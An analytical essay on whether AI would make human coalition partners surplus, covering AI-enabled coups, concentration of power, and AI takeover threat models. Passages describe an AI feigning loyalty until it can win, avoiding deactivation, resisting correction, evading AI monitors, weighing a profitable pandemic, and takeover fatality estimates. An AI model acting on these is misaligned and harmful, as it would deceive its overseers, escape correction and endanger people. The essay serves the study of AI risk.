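Laws about whom such machines must obey may matter as much as what the machines can do. Davidson pointed out that American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law, so a president who wanted to stage a coup could expect little help from them. But he thought it might be legal under current law to build military robots that simply follow the president's instructions. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Rules like these would mean a leader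 still needed some partners even if machines could replace them.

### Ruling afterwards

A coup can be over in a day, but the new ruler then has to run the country. Davidson described a case in Ghana in which officers took power and faced such widespread dissatisfaction that they eventually handed it back to a more democratic government. They had enough force to win but could not make the country function while the rest of society refused to cooperate.

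Davidson thinks that sufficiently powerful AI would change this, because a ruler could use it to replace the people who refused. Replacing them would require AI that could administer the country, keep its factories and farms working, and maintain its own machines. An AI that could only win a coup would leave the coup's leader in much the same position as Ghana's officers.

A ruler's partners would therefore not all become surplus at once. As of 2026, AI has advanced much further in computer work than in physical work, so many of his programmers and analysts would probably become unnecessary before his soldiers and electricians did. If so, he would still need his soldiers, who are the partners best able to overthrow him. If machines could instead fight but not govern, he could drop some of the commanders who helped him win but would still need his officials.

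The ruler also has to know that the AI can do a job before he dismisses the people who do it. If he dismisses his engineers and the AI then fails at something they used to do, he may have trouble getting them back. A cautious ruler would keep some of them for a while after the AI seemed ready, which would make his coalition look oversized.

### Losing leverage without a coup

Legitimacy is unlike the other contributions, because AI could reduce a ruler's need for it without providing any. Davidson observed that leaders who dismantle a democracy from within depend on many helpers, so they must offer a justification those helpers can accept. A leader who has AI to carry out his orders has fewer people to convince.

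Votes are harder to replace. An AI cannot vote, so it has no strength of its own in an election, no matter how many copies are running. An elected leader will still need voters for as long as elections determine who governs.

Hadshar thinks this could stop being true while elections continue. In a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, she argued that nearly everyone now has labour to sell, and nobody can confiscate it the way a government can confiscate land. Those in power need ordinary people to work, which gives ordinary people some leverage over them. If AI could do everything of economic value, most people would have nothing to withhold.

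Meanwhile, organisations with the best AI would grow much stronger. Hadshar compares them to companies whose workforce suddenly becomes 10 or 100 times larger while everyone else's stays the same. Today even a billionaire struggles to turn money into work, because he has to find people who have the right skills, are willing to do the job and can cooperate in large numbers. With AI he could pay for more copies of the AI instead. This would make it easier to use wealth to gain power, which would in turn bring more wealth.

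In her illustration for the United States, citizens keep the vote. Small groups within the parties still choose the candidates, but they rely on biased AI systems run by large technology companies, so they choose people those companies like. Almost nobody has a job, and the candidate who promises the most generous payments wins. A small group behind the scenes decides foreign policy and investment and influences what the public believes.

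Nobody expels anyone in this story, so the number of coalition members would not fall. The voters still belong to the coalition on paper and still receive something from it. They would learn they had become surplus only when they threatened to withdraw support and nothing changed.

Qureshi doubted that people would give up political rights that earlier generations had fought for. Hadshar agreed that Americans would probably keep the vote, so her scenario does not require abolishing it and depends more on the companies' control over candidates. Voters who noticed this control could support outsiders, and competing companies might back rival candidates. Hadshar replied that AI could also make it harder for people to understand what is happening.

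According to Qureshi's summary, Hadshar thinks the strongest objection is that almost everybody would lose from such a concentration of power, including some of today's elites and people at AI companies that fall behind. They would all have a reason to resist it together. Hadshar expects them to find this difficult, but concedes that AI tools might help the majority coordinate far faster than it can now. The same tools could help people stage a coup.

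Another doubt is how long such a regime would last, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both fell. Hadshar answers that both had rivals. Foreign armies conquered Nazi Germany, and she thinks competition with differently run countries helped bring down the Soviet Union. A single power that controlled the whole world would have no such rivals, but a government that still had rivals would be under pressure to keep its country productive.

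Hadshar also said she would not be very worried about extreme concentration if AI stayed at its late-2025 level. Her argument requires AI that can do most or all human work. The tests from 2026 show rapid progress towards this in software and research, but people still do part of the work even in those fields.

### The last partner

An AI could make most of a ruler's partners unnecessary and still leave him dependent on one of them. Suppose his power depends on 100 jobs, and AI can do 99 of them. If each job adds 1 to a total output of 100, the AI can produce 99 by itself, and the person who does the last job can demand no more than 1. If nothing works without the last job, the AI can produce nothing by itself, and that person could demand almost half of the total, or more if he bargains well. In Mohseni's terms, the AI's independence is 0.99 in the first case and 0 in the second.

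Collecting taxes in one of many provinces is like the first case, and keeping the electricity on is like the second. But even an electrician has little leverage if the ruler can choose among a thousand electricians who don't act together.

Which partners are replaced last also depends on whom the AI serves. OpenAI's researchers still choose the goals, judge the results and decide what to release. If an AI serves one leader, he can choose the goals and make the final decisions himself. He can't judge results in fields he doesn't understand, so he would probably need a few trusted experts until AI could judge those results reliably too. These experts would be in a stronger position than the many people the AI had already replaced.

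An AI with its own aims would not need a leader to choose its goals, even at the start. It might still need him for his legal authority, or because soldiers and officials obey him. Once it no longer needed the soldiers and officials, it would not need him to command them.

The people a ruler cannot replace may be outside his coalition. If a foreign company is the only source of the chips he needs, he has to stay on good terms with it. This does not protect his ministers and generals unless the company insists on dealing with them or they control something else he cannot get without them.

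## Would the reasons for keeping surplus partners apply to an AI?

Winners have several reasons to keep partners they could do without, so a minister or general who controls nothing the ruler needs might still keep his place. Most of these reasons depend on a weakness in the winner's position, such as doubt about its support or a rival who can offer its partners more. An AI that can win alone lacks some of these weaknesses but not all of them.

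| Reason to keep a surplus partner | What it depends on | If the AI serves one leader | If the AI has its own aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The winner may be weaker than it thinks | Applies while the leader doubts the AI | Applies while the AI doubts its own strength |
| Rival bids | A rival can win by buying some of the partners | Applies only if a rival also has strong AI | Applies only if there are rival AIs |
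| Threats to leave | One partner can bring the coalition down | No human ally can do this, but a disloyal AI could | No person can do this |
| Fear of being next | A purge needs the help of a possible later victim | No longer applies | Applies only if the AI fears stronger AIs |
| A growing prize | The partner adds more than he takes | Weakens as AI does more of the work | Weakens as AI does more of the work |

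### Reasons that a dominant AI removes

The lobby in the vote-buying example paid extra legislators because a rival could defeat it by winning some of them back. An AI of strength 101 in a group with 100 people doesn't face this risk, since a rival could buy all 100 and still lose. The AI also doesn't need a second partner to keep the first in check, because no human partner can bring down its coalition by leaving.

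The three officers in the junta were safe because each purge needed the help of an officer who would be purged next. A dominant AI needs no such help, so its partners may foresee a purge and be unable to stop it. They would have to act earlier, while the AI or its leader still needed them.

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, modelled why people might fail to act in time. In their model, one movement wants to stop AI from replacing people, and another opposes any such limit. Either may be split into parts that fight separately. Each battle moves the front by one part, until one side has nothing left.

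Suppose the movement for replacement is united and twice as strong as its opponents. The model's formula gives the opponents a 10 per cent chance of winning if they are split into five equal parts and a 33 per cent chance if they unite. Suppose also that each member loses 10 immediately by uniting and gains 10 a year if they win. A member who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year values victory at 200, so the better odds are worth about 47 to him and he joins. If he discounts it at 50 per cent, he values victory at 20 and the better odds at less than 5, so he stays out.

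People who underestimate the threat stay out too. If the five parts believe the other side has only a fifth of their combined strength, the formula gives them an 83 per cent chance of winning whether they unite or not. Park and Tegmark illustrate this with digital artists, some of whom dismissed AI art in 2022 and were losing income to it a year later. Their evidence for that case is mainly a few social media posts, which don't show how common such delay is.

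A ruler's allies could easily make the same mistake. If AI replaces his analysts years before his soldiers, the soldiers would have to take a risk now for analysts whose troubles look nothing like their own.

A partner who enlarges the prize is safer from removal, but only while he adds more than he takes. Mohseni discusses the economics writer Noah Smith's argument that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. Smith reasons that the amount of AI is limited, so it should do the work where its lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. But he notes that if energy can be turned into computing, starving people to make more AI might be advantageous.

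Suppose an AI could produce 10 units with the energy a person uses to produce 4. As long as the person is there, both gain if he does the job he is least bad at, but the AI would gain more by taking his energy. Smith's argument explains how to divide the work among those who remain, but not why a winner would keep them all.

### Human allies as insurance

Uncertainty is the reason for keeping surplus partners that is most likely to still apply once a strong AI exists. A leader who no longer doubts his allies may doubt the AI, which could break down, be compromised in a cyberattack or turn out to have aims of its own. He may not know whether the AI is loyal, because a disloyal one would have reason to behave loyally until it could win without him.

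The number of allies a leader should keep depends on what he fears the AI will do. Suppose he is one of 100 people. If the AI stops working, only people count, so he needs 50 allies for a majority. If it turns against him, he and his allies must outweigh the AI as well as the other people.

| Strength of the AI | Allies he needs while it serves him | Allies he needs if it stops working | Allies he needs if it turns on him |
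|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 80 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| 99 | 0 | 50 | 99 |
| 101 | 0 | 50 | No number is enough |

Human allies therefore protect a leader well if the AI fails, but poorly if a strong AI rebels. In a rebellion, a few technicians who can reliably cut the AI's power are more useful than any number of supporters, because shutting it off leaves the leader in the same position as if it had failed. The leader would still need 50 allies to stay in power after that.

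Surplus allies become less valuable as insurance as the AI shows that it is reliable. If the leader values staying in power at 300 units and the AI has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year, allies who would save him are worth up to 15 units a year. If the chance falls to 0.5 per cent, they are worth up to 1.5. A leader who reasons this way would keep an oversized coalition at first and remove the surplus members after some years without trouble, perhaps long after they had stopped worrying.

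He also can't be sure that the allies he keeps as insurance will help him. While the AI works, they are no threat to him, so he can treat them badly or replace them. If it fails, they have a majority and can replace him. They will be useful in a crisis only if they have reason to prefer him to anyone else they could choose, so he has to keep sharing a good deal with them even when he seems not to need them.

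Rulers have faced a similar problem with their armies. In *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni study elites that build a strong military to protect a nondemocratic regime. These elites must then make concessions to the military or risk a military dictatorship. A leader guarded by an AI with its own aims runs the same risk.

A ruler may find it harder to make a deal with an AI than with generals. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that efforts to motivate AI agents are futile, since a government can't imprison them and their loyalty to a nation or party is only simulated. That claim is too strong if the AI has aims. An AI that wants to make paperclips has reason to avoid deactivation, whether or not it feels anything, because it can't make paperclips while it is off. But the threat of deactivation deters it only if somebody can carry it out, and perhaps nobody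 can once the AI is dominant.

A leader who sheds his human allies may also make it easier for an AI to control him. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that dictatorships are far more vulnerable to an AI takeover than democracies. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies. Those institutions can resist because the president can't dismiss them. Courtiers offer much less protection because a dictator can replace them at will, perhaps on the AI's advice.

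### When an AI might want human partners

An AI with its own aims may have to guess its strength before a struggle begins. Suppose it sees an 80 per cent chance that its strength is 120, enough to win alone, and a 20 per cent chance that it is only 80, in which case it would need 11 people to help it win. If it gives each of them 1 point out of a prize of 100, it is sure to win and keeps 89 points. Acting alone gives it an average of 80 points, so it should take the partners. Once it is more than 89 per cent sure it can win alone, it does better without them.

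An AI might also want help after winning. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that an AI might kill fewer people to keep human allies for a transitional period. Greenblatt also expects a weaker AI to kill more people, because it would have more trouble securing power otherwise. An AI that is unsure of its hold on power may therefore have reason to keep its partners even as it becomes more dangerous to everyone else.

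Rival AIs may also want people's help against one another, but only until one AI wins or the rivals make a deal. Commenting on an essay by the AI writer Matthew Barnett, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that AIs with no concern for people could all gain by agreeing to take what people own, and would probably be competent enough to reach such an agreement.

### Do past coalitions count against the prediction?

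Winners have often kept partners they didn't need, but that is evidence of what an AI or its owner would do only to the extent that their situation resembles that of past winners. Most of the oversized coalitions on record come from parliaments, where the winners face another election, the losers keep their seats and rights, and usually no member can win alone.

Elections give even a dominant party a reason to share power with a smaller one. Konrad Adenauer's Christian Democrats won a majority in West Germany in 1957 but still gave the small German Party two ministries. They had no guarantee of keeping their majority, and they lost it four years later. A ruler whose AI had permanently ended elections would not have this reason to keep a junior partner.

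Protection for losers matters because a party and its former partners may have to deal with each other again next year. If a purged ally loses his command, his money and possibly his life, the winner need not consider future dealings with him. Similar strength among the members matters because, when none can win alone, a partner who is surplus now may be needed later.

Oversized cabinets would therefore be common whether or not a dominant AI would shed its partners, so they are weak evidence about AI. The evidence supporting Riker is weak here too. Students who pay two partners and ignore the other two, and Danish parties that form the smallest majority available, still need some partners, so their behavior is little guide to what a member that needs none would do.

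The large cabinets of African autocracies are closer to the AI case, since elections constrained many of those leaders less. But the main explanation for these cabinets is that leaders included groups that could otherwise have rebelled, and a leader with a dominant AI wouldn't have to fear rebellion. If autocrats had also shared power for decades with groups that couldn't hurt them, that would count strongly against the prediction.

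Some winners keep more partners than they need, which refutes any argument that derives the AI prediction from a universal law that winners never do so. But the prediction can rest on the narrower claim that winners drop a partner when doing so benefits them.

The record of purges looks like a better guide, but it could mislead in either direction. It may exaggerate the danger, because dictators mostly removed people who could overthrow them, and a dominant AI, or a leader protected by one, would have much less to fear from any individual. It may also understate the danger, because those dictators needed soldiers and officials, and each purge risked provoking a coup. Without these restraints, they might have purged far more than the 11 per cent of colleagues that Goldring and Matthews counted. The dictators also had human friendships and lifespans, and an AI's aims might be unlike those of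 any ruler in the data.

### Unneeded or removed?

Whether anyone removes a partner the coalition doesn't need depends on what the others would gain by it.

Suppose a leader controls a prize of 100 and gives ten allies 5 each. An AI then takes over their work and leaves them too weak to resist. He can cut their payments to 0.1 each, which saves him 49. Dismissing them as well would save only 1 more, so he will let them keep their titles if dismissal would cause even a little trouble. The allies lose nearly all their share of the spoils, which is a form of shedding, but he does not expel or harm them. Their lost bargaining power is therefore a much better reason to expect smaller shares than to expect dismissal, and it is a weaker reason still to expect violence.

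People can also disappear from an arrangement without being attacked. Mohseni cites the United States, which lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them. Farmers had nothing against the animals, but they no longer had a reason to breed and feed so many.

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett 2024) and the discussion below it argue that people may be safer than their weakness suggests. As AIs take over the economy, harming people becomes easier but also less useful. Hunter-gatherers today almost never obstruct anyone else's plans, because they are few and have little power. If they ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

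This is a good argument against removal out of fear, which most of the purge evidence concerns, but a weaker one against removal for gain. Farmers, ranchers and miners took much of the hunter-gatherers' land, often without regarding them as a serious threat. Unneeded people may also become dangerous when someone takes the resources they live on. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin thinks people would fight back before an AI's industry killed them by accident, so he expects a takeover to cause either relatively few deaths or extinction.

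People kill wild animals by clearing forests, even when the animals threaten nobody. Barnett considers whether AIs might treat people the same way and gives three reasons to expect better. Unlike animals, people can negotiate, trade and make agreements. They may also enhance their own abilities and keep up with AI. And AIs may adopt norms against harming weaker agents, because each AI could one day be the weaker one.

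The ability to negotiate helps only those who have something to offer or threaten. Enhancement might make some people useful again, but it wouldn't help the others. The argument about norms is another version of the fear of being removed next. But unlike the officers in the junta, a stronger future AI might not need anyone's help to remove weaker AIs. It would spare them only if it respected the norm for its own sake or if others could enforce it. Byrnes similarly objected that among agents who don't care about norms, only rules backed by force will hold.

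### Are people cheap to keep?

An AI that gains nothing from people might still keep them if doing so took almost no time or resources. According to Redwood Research's notes, keeping everyone alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. Greenblatt still expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over, and puts the probability of human extinction at about 25 per cent. Many of the expected deaths would happen during the takeover, when people are still a threat and needing few resources would not protect them. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly puts the resources an AI would gain by killing people at between a billionth and a trillionth, but thinks a takeover has roughly an even chance of killing billions.

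Mohseni accepts that growth could make it possible to satisfy people with a small share of resources, but replies that an AI with no concern for them would still have no reason to do so, because any resources left to people are lost to the AI's goal. People would be provided for only if someone cared about them, and Mohseni calculates how much concern that would take.

In the calculation, the AI needs nothing from people and has all the bargaining power. It gives some weight, between 0 and 1, to people's welfare and the rest to its own goal. Suppose a third of all resources is enough for people to live as well as they did before AI. Once they have that third, another unit of resources would add about 1.1 to their welfare. If the AI's capability is 10, the same unit would add 10 to its own goal. The AI gives people the unit only if 1.1 times the weight on their welfare exceeds 10 times the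 weight on its goal, which requires a weight of about 0.9 on people.

| Capability of the AI | Weight on people's welfare if they still need a third of resources | Weight if their needs shrink as fast as capability grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.48 |

The exact weights depend on the units used to measure each side's welfare, so the trend matters more than the numbers. In the middle column, only an almost perfectly caring AI maintains people's old standard of living. In the last column, growth stops the required weight from rising but doesn't bring it near zero.

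Greenblatt thinks that an extremely small amount of concern could be enough to stop industrial expansion from killing most people. Greenblatt and Mohseni differ partly because Greenblatt is discussing survival, perhaps in shelters, while Mohseni's standard is life as good as before AI. They also picture concern differently. If providing for people took a billionth of an AI's resources, an AI that set aside a millionth for them would have a thousand times what it needed. An AI that compared each use of resources with its main goal might refuse to give up even a billionth, because a billionth of a vast total is still a large amount of whatever it wants.

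If an AI has no aims of its own, the same question arises about the leader who controls it. A leader who mostly wants luxury can have all he wants and still have plenty left for his old allies, but one who wants complete security, or to be remembered as the greatest ruler in history, may never feel he has enough to spare.

Concern for people could also fade if there are many AIs. In another of Mohseni's models, AIs that keep more resources multiply faster. If caring AIs leave people 30 per cent of their resources, an AI that leaves nothing has an advantage unless its expected penalty is at least as large. Suppose monitors catch 80 per cent of uncaring AIs and confiscate half of what they have. The expected penalty is then 40 per cent, so uncaring AIs die out if they are rare. But if the monitors are themselves AIs drawn from the same population, they catch fewer as uncaring AIs spread among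 them. Once more than a quarter of all AIs are uncaring, the expected penalty falls below 30 per cent and the uncaring ones take over.

### Could law protect them?

Barnett's main proposal is to give AIs legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, while they are still too weak to take over. An AI that wants paperclips has less reason to steal them if it can buy them openly, and it risks deactivation if it steals them.

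Byrnes replied that an AI would still look for profitable crimes, and imagined an AI that could expect to double its wealth if the people it worked with died in a pandemic. If it had a 40 per cent chance of being caught starting one, and would then lose everything, it would still end up with 1.2 times its present wealth on average. The crime would lose money on average only if the chance of being caught exceeded 50 per cent. Barnett answered that near-term AIs would face severe retaliation, and that good institutions could remove most such incentives.

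Both may be right about different periods. Suppose an AI could seize property worth 100 from the people it trades with, and discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. If trade with them earns it 10 a year, that trade is worth 200, so it gains more by obeying the law. If it later needs them less and trade earns it only 2 a year, the trade is worth 40, less than the property, and only punishment can stop the seizure. Mohseni argues that once people have no leverage, the law must be enforced either by another AI, whose concern for people then matters, or by a constraint built into the AI itself.

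The same is true of a leader's allies. If his AI obeys him even when he breaks the law, their legal rights protect them only as far as he allows. If the AI refuses illegal orders, those rights may protect even an ally who has no other power.

### What the AI or its leader would have to want

Mohseni agrees with Barnett that if an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything people have, people lose nothing when it stops needing them. Their disagreement is therefore largely about whether an AI's wants have a limit. Barnett also allows that AIs might extort concessions from people, but expects a growing economy to leave people no worse off than if AI had never existed. Mohseni's pessimism about people's standard of living requires an AI that can always use more land, energy and materials. For Barnett to be right, an AI must either want little of what people need or be one that trade,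 norms or institutions can restrain after people have lost their economic importance.

Limited wants would still not protect everything that people value. Mohseni shows that people who also want to be able to correct the AI need even one with a limited goal to care about them, because correction might stop it from pursuing that goal. The better their oversight works, the more the AI has to care about them to accept it. Suppose people value control as much as consumption, and the AI already has all it wants. Its aims must give their welfare a weight of at least 0.5 if they would use full control to correct it half the time, and at least 0.67 if they would always correct it.

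Members of a ruling coalition usually want power as well as comfort. A rich enough leader or AI could easily give every former ally a generous pension, but it couldn't give each of them a veto without losing some control over its own decisions. Riker's zero-sum condition may therefore describe the division of power fairly well even where everything else is plentiful. A surplus partner could keep his house and income long after losing his say in decisions.
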